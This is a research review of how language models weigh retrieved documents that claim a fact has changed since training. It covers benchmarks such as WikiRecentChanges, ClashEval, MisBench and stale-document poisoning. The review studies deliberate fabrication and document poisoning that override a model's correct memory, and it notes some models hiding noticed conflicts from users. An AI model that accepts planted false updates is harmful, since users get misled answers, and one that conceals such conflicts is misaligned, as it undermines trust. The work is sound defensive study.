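For facts that change often, a rough estimate of f is enough. A real change is more likely than not whenever f is below r × p/(1 − p). For the chief executive this limit is 0.18, so if it is certain that false claims turn up for fewer than one in ten unchanged companies, the model can accept the change without a more exact figure. The probability of a real change would be 78% if the true figure were 5%, and 99% if it were 0.1%. For the near-fixed fact the limit is 0.0009. Hardly anyone could show that a source is that reliable, so the objection holds in this case and the model should keep its old answer.

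Pham and Tran's results also suggest that a rough value for π can be good enough. Their overall GRACE score changed by less than two points as π went from 0.1 to 0.5. But on ClashEval, the Llama version gave its answers an average probability of 49% when only 18% of them were right, and setting π to the true share of unaltered documents barely narrowed the gap.

Published error rates are of limited help in estimating f, because f is the chance of meeting a false change claim about this particular fact. Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, reports an estimate that at least 3.3% of English Wikipedia's facts are inconsistent. If f were as high as 0.033, the model should still be 84% sure that there is a new chief executive. The real f for a given company is probably much lower, since few of those inconsistencies will be false reports of a change.

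Deliberate deception is much harder for the model to handle. A forger picks a target, so f can be 0.5 for one company's chief executive while it stays below 0.01 for everyone else's, and a model that relies on the average will be confidently wrong about the targeted company. Even a modest share of bad documents makes high reliability difficult. With errors limited to 5% of its answers, Pham and Tran's system using Qwen could answer 93% of the ClashEval questions when no documents were altered, but only 16% when 10% of them were.

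A model can do better than the average by considering who could have put the document in its context. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) mentions earlier findings that models weigh the credibility of sources but can also trust the context too much. The operator of an application often knows more about the source than the model. A company that supplies its own staff records can tell the model that false entries are very rare. If the model is reading pages that anyone could have written about a contested takeover, neither it nor the operator has good grounds for assuming a low f.

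## Do models accept fabricated updates as readily as genuine ones?

In the experiment that allows the closest comparison, most models accepted fabricated updates at least as readily as genuine ones. Wallat and colleagues gave eight models a true or a false paragraph about each of roughly 2,350 facts that changed in 2025. Six of the eight adopted the false answers more often than the true ones, and the other two adopted the true ones only slightly more often. Earlier experiments tested only whether a model follows a document that contradicts its memory, and their results conflicted.

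### Earlier experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made false documents by swapping names in true ones. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the US declaration of war in 1917, then asked who the United States fought in the First World War. They tested T5, a Google language model they had trained to answer questions from a supplied passage, and counted only the questions it had answered correctly from the original passage. When trained on Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, T5 ignored the altered passage and gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. When trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, it did so in up to 75%. T5 did this most often on questions like those it had seen in training, and larger versions relied on memory more.

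In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the swapped documents were too clumsy to be convincing. For example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the US capital leaves its mention of the Washington Monument in place. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often kept their old answers when given such documents. So the researchers had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting each false answer. One passage named Jeff Dean as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, when the model's own answer was Demis Hassabis.

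These passages worked far better. When the context held two of them and none supporting the model's own answer, GPT-4 kept its answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it chose either that answer or the one in the passages, and ChatGPT did so in 3.7%. When the context held one passage supporting each answer, the figures rose to 65.4% and 43.0%.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) took questions that models got wrong from memory and supplied a real document with the right answer. For example, a model might say that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the document says cholera. Across six sets of questions and three open models, the models kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B gave the right answer about 77% of the time, and most of their remaining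 errors were new wrong answers. Models were more likely to keep the old answer if the document also mentioned it. That could matter for genuine updates, because a story about a player's transfer usually names the old club.

These studies show that models usually follow a coherent document over what they remember. They can't show whether models follow true documents more often than false ones, because the studies used different models, questions and documents. They also provide little evidence about claims that a fact has changed, since the answer to the question about the enemy in 1917 has always been Germany, and the document about Tesla corrects a mistake about the past.

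### How WikiRecentChanges works

Wallat and colleagues built WikiRecentChanges, a set of questions to test facts that really had changed. They started from a copy of the Wikidata database dated 3 December 2025 and chose 27 kinds of fact that can change, such as a player's team or a politician's office, and 18 that they treated as stable, such as a person's birthplace, father or native language. Among the changeable facts, they kept only entries with a start date or event date in 2025. They used these dates instead of the simpler method of comparing an old copy of Wikidata with a new one, which would have mixed real changes with late edits to old facts. The largest groups of updated facts are sports teams (850), positions held (448) and awards (441).

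Qwen-3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, then generated a false answer to each question of the same kind as the true one, such as another club in the same league for a footballer's club. The model then wrote a paragraph of three or four sentences that presented the false answer as established fact and gave the date of the supposed change. For example, Gianluca Gaetano plays for Cagliari, but the false paragraph says he moved from Napoli to Atalanta in July 2025 and helped Atalanta in its run to the Serie A title.

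Qwen-3-14B also wrote the true paragraphs, working from Wikipedia pages, so that the two kinds would match in length and tone. The researchers read 50 of each and found that all of them supported the intended answer. Average perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict, was close for the two kinds, at 20.7 for the true paragraphs and 22.9 for the false ones.

Stable and updated facts were each paired with true and false paragraphs, giving four combinations. The model received a sceptical prompt, with instructions to evaluate critically whether to trust the paragraph and not to "default to using the context just because it's provided".

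All eight models have open weights. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B answer directly, while the other six write out their reasoning first. Phi-4-mini's cutoff is March 2025, and the others' are before 2025. The researchers report results without any document for seven of the models, which answered 4% to 12% of the updated questions correctly, compared with 34% to 57% of the stable ones. The researchers suspect that the few correct answers about 2025 came from lucky guesses and from announcements made before the cutoff.

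### Genuine and fabricated updates side by side

The table shows how often each model gave the answer that its paragraph supported.

| Model | True paragraph, updated fact | False paragraph, updated fact | False paragraph, stable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
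| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5% | 86.1% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 44.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 60.6% | 57.8% |

The comparison of the first two columns is this report's own reading of the full results in Wallat and colleagues' appendix. They concentrate instead on true paragraphs about updated facts and false paragraphs about stable ones, where knowing how changeable a fact is should be enough to decide whether to accept the paragraph.

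They set the middle column aside because they say memory and context agree there, which is true of some questions. In one, the false paragraph says Juan Soto was traded to the Padres in 2025, and the Padres are also the team in the model's memory. But when given the false paragraphs, the models repeated their closed-book answers in only 7% to 20% of cases, so this overlap can't explain much of the column.

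On average, the models adopted 73% of the true updates and 77% of the false ones. The gap probably comes from how the paragraphs were written rather than from the updates being false. Qwen-3-14B wrote each false paragraph around a single answer, whereas a paragraph from a Wikipedia page may mention several clubs or awards, which makes the right one harder to pick out.

OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models reject updates more often, but they reject true and false ones at similar rates. GPT-OSS-120B repeated its closed-book answer in 19.1% of cases after a true paragraph and in 20.0% after a false one. If half of the documents a user supplied were false, the answers GPT-OSS-120B took from them would be right 51% of the time.

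This small advantage may not come from the model's judgment of the paragraph at all. GPT-OSS-120B got 11.5% of the updated questions right with no document, and it gave the false answer 7.4% of the time while reading the true paragraph. The researchers subtract such background rates when they measure a paragraph's influence on a model, and doing the same here leaves 52.2 points for the true updates and 53.2 for the false ones.

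Accepting a false update isn't necessarily bad reasoning, since nothing in the prompt indicated that half the paragraphs in this test were false. A careful human reader without other sources would have made many of the same mistakes.

Adopting the false answers in the last column is less justified, since the models often had the right answer in memory. GPT-OSS-120B adopted 77.4% of the false answers about stable facts when it did not already have the right answer, and 43.0% when it did. For Qwen-3-8B the figures were 94.4% and 77.6%. The 34-point difference for GPT-OSS-120B is large, although Wallat and colleagues describe prior knowledge as having little to no effect on acceptance. For updated facts the effect nearly disappears. GPT-OSS-120B adopted the false answer 57.2% of the time on the few questions where it already had the new answer, and 61.0% of the time on the rest.

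Most of the false paragraphs about stable facts didn't mention a recent change. One describes Bert Folkard, an Australian, as a New Zealand scientist born in Wellington. These paragraphs therefore test how a model responds to being contradicted, so the last column can't show how often a model would accept a report that a normally stable fact had just changed.

### Adding today's date

A sceptical prompt may not be enough if the model fails to account for the time since its training cutoff. The researchers therefore tried a second version that began with today's date and the model's cutoff, and a third that also told the model to pay special attention to whether the answer would change over time. The figures below are for updated facts, with the rate for the true paragraph first and the false paragraph second.

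| Model | Standard prompt | With dates | With dates and a request to consider change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5% / 86.2% | 86.4% / 92.3% | 87.1% / 92.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% / 44.7% | 63.8% / 54.0% | 71.6% / 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% / 60.6% | 70.6% / 65.5% | 74.5% / 74.1% |

Stating the dates raised Qwen-3-8B's acceptance rate by 5.9 points for true updates and 6.1 points for false ones. Five of the six reasoning models accepted more of both kinds. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accepted slightly fewer of each.

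Under Bayes' rule, any report of a change becomes more believable as more time passes since the model's training cutoff, whether the report is true or false. Adding the date to a prompt should therefore reduce stale answers, but it should not improve protection against fabrications.

Asking GPT-OSS to consider change had a worse effect. With only the dates, GPT-OSS-20B accepted true updates almost 10 points more often than false ones. Adding the request to consider change raised its acceptance of true updates by 7.8 points and of false ones by 14.8, which cut the gap to less than 3 points. In GPT-OSS-120B, the request cut the gap from 5 points to 0.4.

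### Where the reasoning breaks down

To use a fact's changeability well, a model has to detect that the document contradicts its memory, identify whether the fact is of a kind that changes, and accept or reject the document accordingly. Wallat and colleagues looked for each step in the written reasoning of one small and one large model. For each model, they took 1,000 answers about stable facts paired with false paragraphs and 1,000 about updated facts paired with true ones, and used Qwen-3-14B as the judge.

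| Step found in the reasoning | Qwen-3-8B, stable and false | Qwen-3-8B, updated and true | GPT-OSS-120B, stable and false | GPT-OSS-120B, updated and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the conflict | 16.8% | 10.2% | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Recognises whether the fact can change | 16.9% | 29.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| Uses this to accept or reject | 3.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 62.9% |

The researchers chose the stable questions so that each model knew the answer to half of them. Ideally, then, a model would mention a conflict in 50% of cases. Qwen-3-8B mentioned one in only 17%, so it usually failed at the first step. GPT-OSS-120B came close, at 42%. It also recognised whether the fact could change in 79% of cases, but it used that knowledge in only 3.5%. For example, it could write that birthplaces don't change and still give the false birthplace.

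GPT-OSS-120B did much better at the last step with updated facts. In 63% of cases, it accepted the new answer because it reasoned that the fact could change, often without mentioning a conflict. These rates seem to result from the prompt that asked about change, since under the standard prompt the researchers found such reasoning in only 20% of its answers about true updates.

Under the third prompt, GPT-OSS-120B used this kind of reasoning nearly as often for false updates (59.8%) as for true ones (60.6%). A model could carry out all three steps perfectly and still accept every fabricated transfer, because the steps only test whether a change is possible, not whether it happened.

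One of the published reasoning texts shows how this happens. GPT-OSS-20B was asked which team the footballer Adriano Grimaldi plays for and given a paragraph that named 1. FC Nürnberg. It wrote that its knowledge ended in June 2024, that the paragraph could be inaccurate, and that it had no other information. It then accepted Nürnberg because the claim seemed plausible, a reason that would apply to almost any other German club.

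The request to consider change affected the reasoning far more than the answers. When the researchers added the request to prompts that already included dates, GPT-OSS-120B went from reasoning about change in 25% of its answers about true updates to 61%, while its correct answers rose from 70.6% to 74.5%. It adopted 57.0% of the false answers about stable facts before the request and 57.5% after it. Wallat and colleagues offer two explanations. The written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces the answer, as other research has found. Training data may also rarely connect how often a fact changes with which answer to choose, even though earlier work suggests that models encode which facts can change.

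Even the models' reasoning about change does not track dates very well. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that a true paragraph about an updated fact came from 2025, after its cutoff, the share of its answers that included reasoning about change fell from 28.1% to 20.2%. In Qwen-3-8B it fell from 20.5% to 11.1%. An increase would make more sense, since a document from after the cutoff can report a change the model has missed. Moving all the dates one year further into the future also slightly reduced such reasoning in Qwen-3-8B, although moving them by five or ten years increased it.

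Every updated fact in WikiRecentChanges did change, so the set doesn't include false reports of a change, such as a report that Aaron Judge has left the Yankees. In those cases, a model would be right to keep the answer it learned in training.

The questions about awards are also a weak point, because somebody who wins an award in 2025 keeps the earlier ones. A model can name a real award from memory and still be marked wrong. Almost a fifth of the updated questions are about awards.

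The paragraphs also lacked much of what a reader would normally use to judge whether an update is genuine. None named a publisher, the model saw only one per question, and the same system wrote them all. Models might judge better with search results from several outlets. Most of the models tested were also small, although Llama-3.3-70B, one of the largest, was no better than the small ones at distinguishing genuine updates from fabricated ones.

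### When a user also takes a side

In a conversation, the user often has a view too. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Before each question, the prompt contained a right or wrong assertion attributed to the user, to a document, to both or to neither. The researchers used the same templates for both sources, so only the attribution and correctness differed.

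On the mathematics questions, a correct assertion from a document multiplied GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly by an estimated 2.6, compared with 1.2 for a correct assertion from a user. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 pairings of a model with a question set. The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant seems to increase the influence of documents relative to users. In the Llama family, the average ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 before that training to 0.85 after it.

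The models accepted correct assertions more often than they resisted wrong ones. When a model's own answer was wrong and the assertion was right, it switched to the right answer 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the questions. When its own answer was right and the assertion was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the helpful assertions but resists fewer than half of the harmful ones. Between 67% and 96% of the models fit this definition.

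None of these questions involved a change in the world. A model can, in principle, check an assertion about a mathematics problem by working out the answer itself, and reasoning before it answers helps. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on the mathematics questions without assertions rose from 50% to 95%. The share of the estimated influence on its answers that came from its own knowledge rose from 26% to 57%.

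Li and colleagues also found that models were better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones after further training on examples in which the user and the document were right or wrong in various combinations. This can teach a model to rely on its memory when that memory is correct, but a model has no correct memory of events after its training cutoff.

### Tests on newer models

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) later put similar questions to more capable models, covering changes after 1 February 2026 that included new company officers and revised drug labels. Without a search tool, the models judged true and false claims about these changes correctly 45.7% to 58.4% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Some of the changes, such as those of company officers, are partly predictable, so a model could score a little above 50% without knowing about them.

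*FutureBench* (2026) gives models true and false passages about events before and after their cutoffs. Without a passage, the models' accuracy on the later events was between 1.3% and 10.0%. GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini adopted more than 91% of the false answers about those events, and prompting either model for verification made little difference.

The verification prompt did affect other models, though not always as intended. The reasoning model o4-mini adopted false answers 13.7 percentage points more often. It began to accept the false answer to 251 questions and stopped accepting it for only five. Claude 3.7 became more cautious and stopped adopting the false answer in 247 cases. It declined to answer in 243 of these and answered correctly in the other four.

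This caution also lowered Claude 3.7's accuracy on true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%, and turned 290 previously correct answers into refusals. So the prompt made the model less willing to answer from any passage, true or false. That may be worthwhile where a false answer does far more harm than a missing one, as with a drug dose, but it does not improve the model's ability to tell true passages from false ones.

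*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports a result that can be read as more encouraging. The researchers gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, single news passages along with the date and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models labeled 97.9% of the fabricated passages and 45.7% of the genuine ones as fabricated. The researchers conclude that the models cannot tell invented news from real news.

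That conclusion seems too strong, since a 52-point gap means that the models' answers do carry information. A "no" is good evidence that a passage is genuine, because the models gave that answer for only 2% of the fabrications. A "yes" is much weaker evidence of fabrication, because if one passage in five were fabricated, about 65% of the passages they flagged would be real news. It is unclear what the models reacted to. The fabricated articles may have had a recognisable style or reported unusually convenient events, and a better forger could avoid both.

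The models also did not act on this suspicion when asked to forecast an event. They followed the fabricated article and gave the invented event as the reason for their forecast. So models can behave very differently when asked directly whether an article is authentic than when given a task that merely uses it. The WikiRecentChanges prompt falls between these two cases because models had to give a critical evaluation and an answer in the same response.

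Newer models also adopt false claims about matters they know well. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on specialist questions in health, psychology and economics. They used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. In one case, a man with a stab wound to the chest has fluid pressing on his heart, and doctors should drain the sac around the heart. The researchers had a model write a convincing article, with references, that recommends draining the space around the lungs instead.

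When shown a fabricated article, the models chose the wrong answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of all responses mentioned that the article conflicted with the model's existing knowledge, and the models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and the two open-weight models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation for the user.

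These were fixed facts, so each model had good reason to reject the article. Luo and colleagues also had the five models rate how plausible each false article was. In tasks such as updating a hospital protocol, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible articles but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. An invented transfer between two clubs in the same league would probably rank among the most plausible.

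## Which facts can be overridden this way?

A false document can override a model's memory of almost any kind of fact, including facts that cannot change. Experiments don't show that models reliably accept a new team for a player more readily than a new birthplace, although they should, because only the team can have changed since the cutoff. Wallat and colleagues found that even when a model identified a fact as fixed, it rarely used that to reject a false answer. The plausibility of the new answer and the model's confidence in the old one more clearly affect whether the model accepts the new answer.

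### Two studies with opposite results

In 2024, two groups at the University of Copenhagen tested whether changeable facts are easier to override than fixed ones and reached opposite conclusions.

*MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) sorts 35 kinds of fact from Wikidata into three groups. Twelve have one permanent answer, such as a birthplace, ten have several permanent answers, such as a country's neighbours, and 13 have an answer that changes over time, such as a player's team. The facts with several permanent answers are a control. A model's training text mentions a footballer with several clubs, much as it mentions France with several neighbours, so having several answers can't by itself explain a difference between the control facts and those that change.

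In tests on six models with seven billion parameters each, a simple classifier that read a model's internal state could tell the changing facts from those with several permanent answers 74% to 88% of the time, even for kinds of fact it had not been trained on. A classifier that used only the wording of the sentences was right 60% of the time. So the models held some information about which facts can change.

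Fierro and colleagues tested overriding only on facts that a model already answered correctly and with confidence. The prompt began with "Imagine that", gave a false answer of the same kind as the true one, and ended with an unfinished sentence about the fact for the model to complete. Five of the six models gave the false answer more often for facts that change over time than for facts with one permanent answer. Llama-2-Chat gave it 52.6% of the time for changing facts and 39.7% for permanent ones. The sixth model, the original LLaMA, gave it less often for changing facts (58.8%) than for permanent ones (71.8%).

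"Imagine that" is a request to suppose something, and a model that follows instructions should do so even for a birthplace. The test therefore measures how hard an old answer is to displace, not whether the model treats a report as credible.

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead sorted facts by their edit history. It classed a fact as static if nobody had edited its Wikidata entry and temporal if the entry had more than one edit. It also included 694 disputable facts from controversial Wikipedia articles, where editors kept reversing each other's changes. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage, either unaltered or with the answer replaced by a similar one. The table shows how often each model switched to the passage's answer.

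| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

Static facts were the easiest to override in all three models. Marjanović and colleagues concluded that the facts that change most often will be the hardest to update with retrieved documents, which would be a problem for anyone relying on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to keep a model current.

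Llama-2-Chat switched answers 17 points less often for temporal facts than for static ones, but it repeated its old answer only 3 points more often. Most of the gap comes from cases where the model gave a third answer or had agreed with the passage from the start.

### Why the results differ

Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, reran both studies and then applied each study's test to the other's facts. Llama-2-Chat is the one model with results for all four combinations:

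| Facts | Test | Fixed facts overridden | Changeable facts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan | "Imagine that" | 38.7% | 52.4% |
| MuLan | Wikipedia-style passage | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| DynamicQA | "Imagine that" | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| DynamicQA | Wikipedia-style passage | 72.5% | 57.7% |

The direction of the result depends on which group's facts are used, and hardly at all on the test. This suggests that the difference comes from how each group decided which facts count as changeable. Of DynamicQA's 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had only two edits, and Dey and colleagues say those edits may be corrections or synonyms. Some questions, such as who directed a film, have answers that can't change. An entry's edit count mostly reflects how much attention it has received, so results on DynamicQA are weak evidence about facts that change in the world.

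The two sets also differ in how much the models knew. After Dey and colleagues fixed an error in DynamicQA's scoring code, its three models answered only 12% to 23% of the static and temporal questions correctly without a passage, so in most cases there was no correct memory to override.

MuLan's facts are better suited to answering this question, but its result doesn't hold up well in newer models. Dey and colleagues ran the MuLan test on three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. In the 4B model, facts that change over time were overridden more often than permanent ones (47.4% versus 37.7%). The 1B and 12B models showed almost no difference.

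A larger replication also found no clear link between how changeable a fact is and how easily it is overridden. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked about the same fact. On average, the models kept their memorised answer for 58% of official languages, 30% of capitals, and 7% each of company headquarters and company founders. The last two rates were the same even though a company can move its headquarters but can't change who founded it. The rate for founders was low partly because the smaller models often didn't know who the founders were.

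The wording of the question mattered more than the kind of fact. When a sentence beginning "Of course" replaced a plain question, the rate at which Qwen3-14B kept to the capital it remembered changed by 95 percentage points. A study that uses only one wording therefore can't establish which kinds of fact are easy to override.

### Plausibility and confidence

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the answers in documents. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from news stories by factors from 0.1 to 10, changed years by up to a century, and replaced names and places with versions that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. When a model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

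The further the altered value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. For the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation, the reference answer was 30 mg and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o had said Kharkiv; the right answer is Simferopol. It accepted an altered document that gave Sevastopol, but not one that gave "Simpsonsopolis".

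The model was also less likely to adopt the document's answer when it was more confident in its own. Wu and colleagues found that for every 10-percentage-point rise in the probability the model gave its own answer before it received the document, the chance of it adopting the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

This is reasonable when a document claims that the record was always wrong, since a model that is nearly certain of a birthplace has probably seen it many times, but it is a mistake when the document claims a change after the cutoff, because certainty about the past doesn't rule out a later change.

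The same problem affects one of the remedies that Wu and colleagues propose. The method compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, after putting both on a common scale, and keeps the more confident answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which GPT-4o kept a wrong answer despite a correct document, from 2.1% to 8.5%. That error matters most when a fact has changed since the training cutoff, because the model's remembered answer is then wrong.

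Distance from the old value is also a crude guide to whether a change could have happened, because that depends on how far, and in which direction, this kind of value can move in the time since the cutoff. The Olympic record for the men's 100 metres is 9.63 seconds, so a claimed new record of 9.60 is believable. A 20% alteration is small in ClashEval's terms, but it would change the record to either 7.7 seconds, which is beyond any human runner, or 11.6 seconds, which is possible only if officials annul a great many results. A small company's share price can triple in a year.

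Anyone inventing a change can choose an ordinary one, such as a new finance director or a slightly higher dose, while real changes are sometimes extraordinary. A model that judges claims by plausibility alone will therefore accept most careful fabrications and reject some of the biggest real changes. In July 2025, for example, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished its districts. *ViAdminShift* is based on this reform. A model trained before then learned from a great deal of text that assumes the old map, so a false report that a district had a new chairman would look far more likely to it than a true report of the reform.

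The number of other facts that a claim disturbs is a more useful measure than its size. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, criticise tests that insert false facts such as the United Kingdom being part of Oceania. That claim clashes with everything a model knows about British teams in European football, for example. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on false facts about subjects that Wikipedia often mentions together with the true answer, it answered only 17.9% of questions about related facts correctly. Vietnam's reform also disturbs thousands of facts, but they all change consistently, and other reports from the time should reflect those changes. A fabricated reform would need the same support from other reports.

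### False claims about the future

In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikidata to build MisBench, a set of more than ten million false passages. For a "factual conflict", they replaced the right answer with a wrong one of the same type. For a "temporal conflict", they also added start and end dates in the future. The temporal passages are false statements with future dates, although they describe them as outdated information.

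When asked whether each passage was misinformation, all twelve models flagged more of the temporal passages than the factual ones. On simple claims where the model knew the right answer, GPT-4o flagged 99.3% of the temporal passages and 91.4% of the factual ones, while Qwen2.5-7B flagged 48.3% and 14.2%.

The dates in MisBench's temporal passages probably explain most of the difference in detection rates, so the results are weak evidence that models can spot fabricated updates. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 99.3% of the temporal passages whether or not it knew the fact. On factual passages, it flagged 68.9% when it knew the fact and 58.7% when it didn't. A passage that describes the 2030s as if they had already happened is suspicious whatever its subject. A typical change claim has a date after the model's cutoff but before the present, and MisBench doesn't test those. The benchmark's detection rates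 also cover only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would score 100%.

When Peng and colleagues paired each question with a single false passage, every model they tested kept its correct answer less than 20% of the time.

Future dates can also make a model too cautious. Zheng and colleagues wrote realistic fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, storms and a World Cup. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 73% of the questions about these events, even with methods that put the relevant facts in the context. Many of the questions required several steps of reasoning, so the dates may not be the only cause.

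### Four hard cases

**A capital city has moved.** At least five countries have moved their capitals since 1990, including Nigeria, Kazakhstan and Myanmar. With about 190 countries, the chance that a given country moves its capital is roughly 0.07% a year, or 0.1% over 18 months. One report from an ordinary news source raises that 0.1% to about 8%, as in the earlier calculation for a near-fixed fact.

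But governments usually plan such a move for years. Indonesia passed a law in 2022 to replace Jakarta as its capital with a new city, Nusantara, so a model trained after that should give a report of the move a much higher starting probability. It should give almost no probability to a report that Poland's capital is now London. The other explanation, that everyone had recorded the old capital wrongly, can be ignored for a well-known country.

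**A medical recommendation has been reversed.** This happens regularly. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy not to give them peanuts until age three. US guidelines published in 2017 recommend introducing peanuts to the same group in the first year of life. The old record of the advice was accurate, but the belief behind the advice had been wrong all along, since children's immune systems did not change in between.

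A model reading about a reversal like this has to update what it has learned about both the advice and the biology. It can accept that the advice has changed if the organization that issues it says so, but it should weigh the new biological claim against all the evidence it has learned. The fabricated advice on treating a stab wound, from the test by Luo and colleagues, fails on the biology, because a change in official advice can't alter where fluid collects in the chest.

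**A birthplace has been "corrected".** A birthplace can't change, although a city can get a new name or end up in a different country. Any other correction can only be right if the old record was wrong. The audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that Wikidata often listed the foundry that cast a bronze sculpture as its creator. For example, it credited Alberto Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* to the Susse Frères foundry. Correcting that entry is right even though the sculpture hasn't changed.

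The model's confidence can help determine how much evidence should change its answer. A single article should not change its answer about someone as famous as Soto, but a decent source should be enough for someone as obscure as Rybovalov, whose birthplace GPT-4o got wrong. A recent date on the article adds nothing by itself, but it could matter if the article reports a new discovery, such as a birth certificate.

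**A physical constant has been "redefined".** In physics, a real redefinition leaves nature unchanged. In 2019 an international agreement fixed the exact value of the Planck constant to define the kilogram. The new value differed from the best earlier measurement only from the eighth digit on. A document that reports a change this small can be true, but one that reports a change of 5% is almost certainly false.

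The speed of light has been exactly 299,792,458 metres per second since 1983, because the metre is defined by it. A better measurement can't correct that number, since any discrepancy would alter the length of the metre instead. The number could change only if the world agreed on a different metre or second. By contrast, physicists still have to measure the gravitational constant, and they know it to only about five digits, so a report that a new experiment has corrected the fifth digit is quite believable.

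## What do dates on documents do to a model's choice?

Dates on documents affect a model's answer, but often not in the way they should. A model given a single document tends to follow it even when the document has an old date. Given two versions of the same page, many models choose between them based on an irrelevant date, although the strongest recent models mostly avoid this mistake.

Dates are hard to use partly because a document can have several. A newspaper article written in August 2024 might list Juan Soto as a New York Yankees player. If a search tool downloads the article today, its fetch date is today. The claim about Soto's team was true only until he joined the Mets, and that end date determines whether the article can answer a question about the present. The article can't include the end date because nobody knew it in August 2024.

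### An outdated document against a correct memory

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which an official source reversed its position: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a four-decade-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies. For each case, the researchers wrote one document supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer, in the same format and from dated official sources. They call the harm from the old document "stale-document poisoning".

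To measure this harm, they first asked each question without a document and kept only the questions the model got right. They then added the outdated document and counted how many answers became wrong. In the most neutral version of the medical test, the document was one line with a year and the old recommendation, and the prompt didn't say what to do with it. Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. When the prompt said to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. Each of these percentages is based on just over 50 questions. Outside medicine, the losses in the neutral version were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen.

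A false label could do similar damage. Replacing the neutral heading with one that called the documentation "most current", still with no instruction, raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but barely changed Llama's.

The neutral figures are the best evidence about the models' own judgement. Most of the study's other results come from prompts that labelled the document "most current" and told the model to follow it, so a model that gave the old answer was following instructions. With those prompts, four open models lost between 17% and 91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the subject. Larger models did no better overall. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly with no document. When given one outdated document, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy.

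When the researchers gave six open models the up-to-date medical document, the models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes and kept all their correct answers, which shows that they could use a document when it was right. The correction rates aren't directly comparable with the poisoning rates, because they cover questions the models had got wrong, where no correct memory competed with the document.

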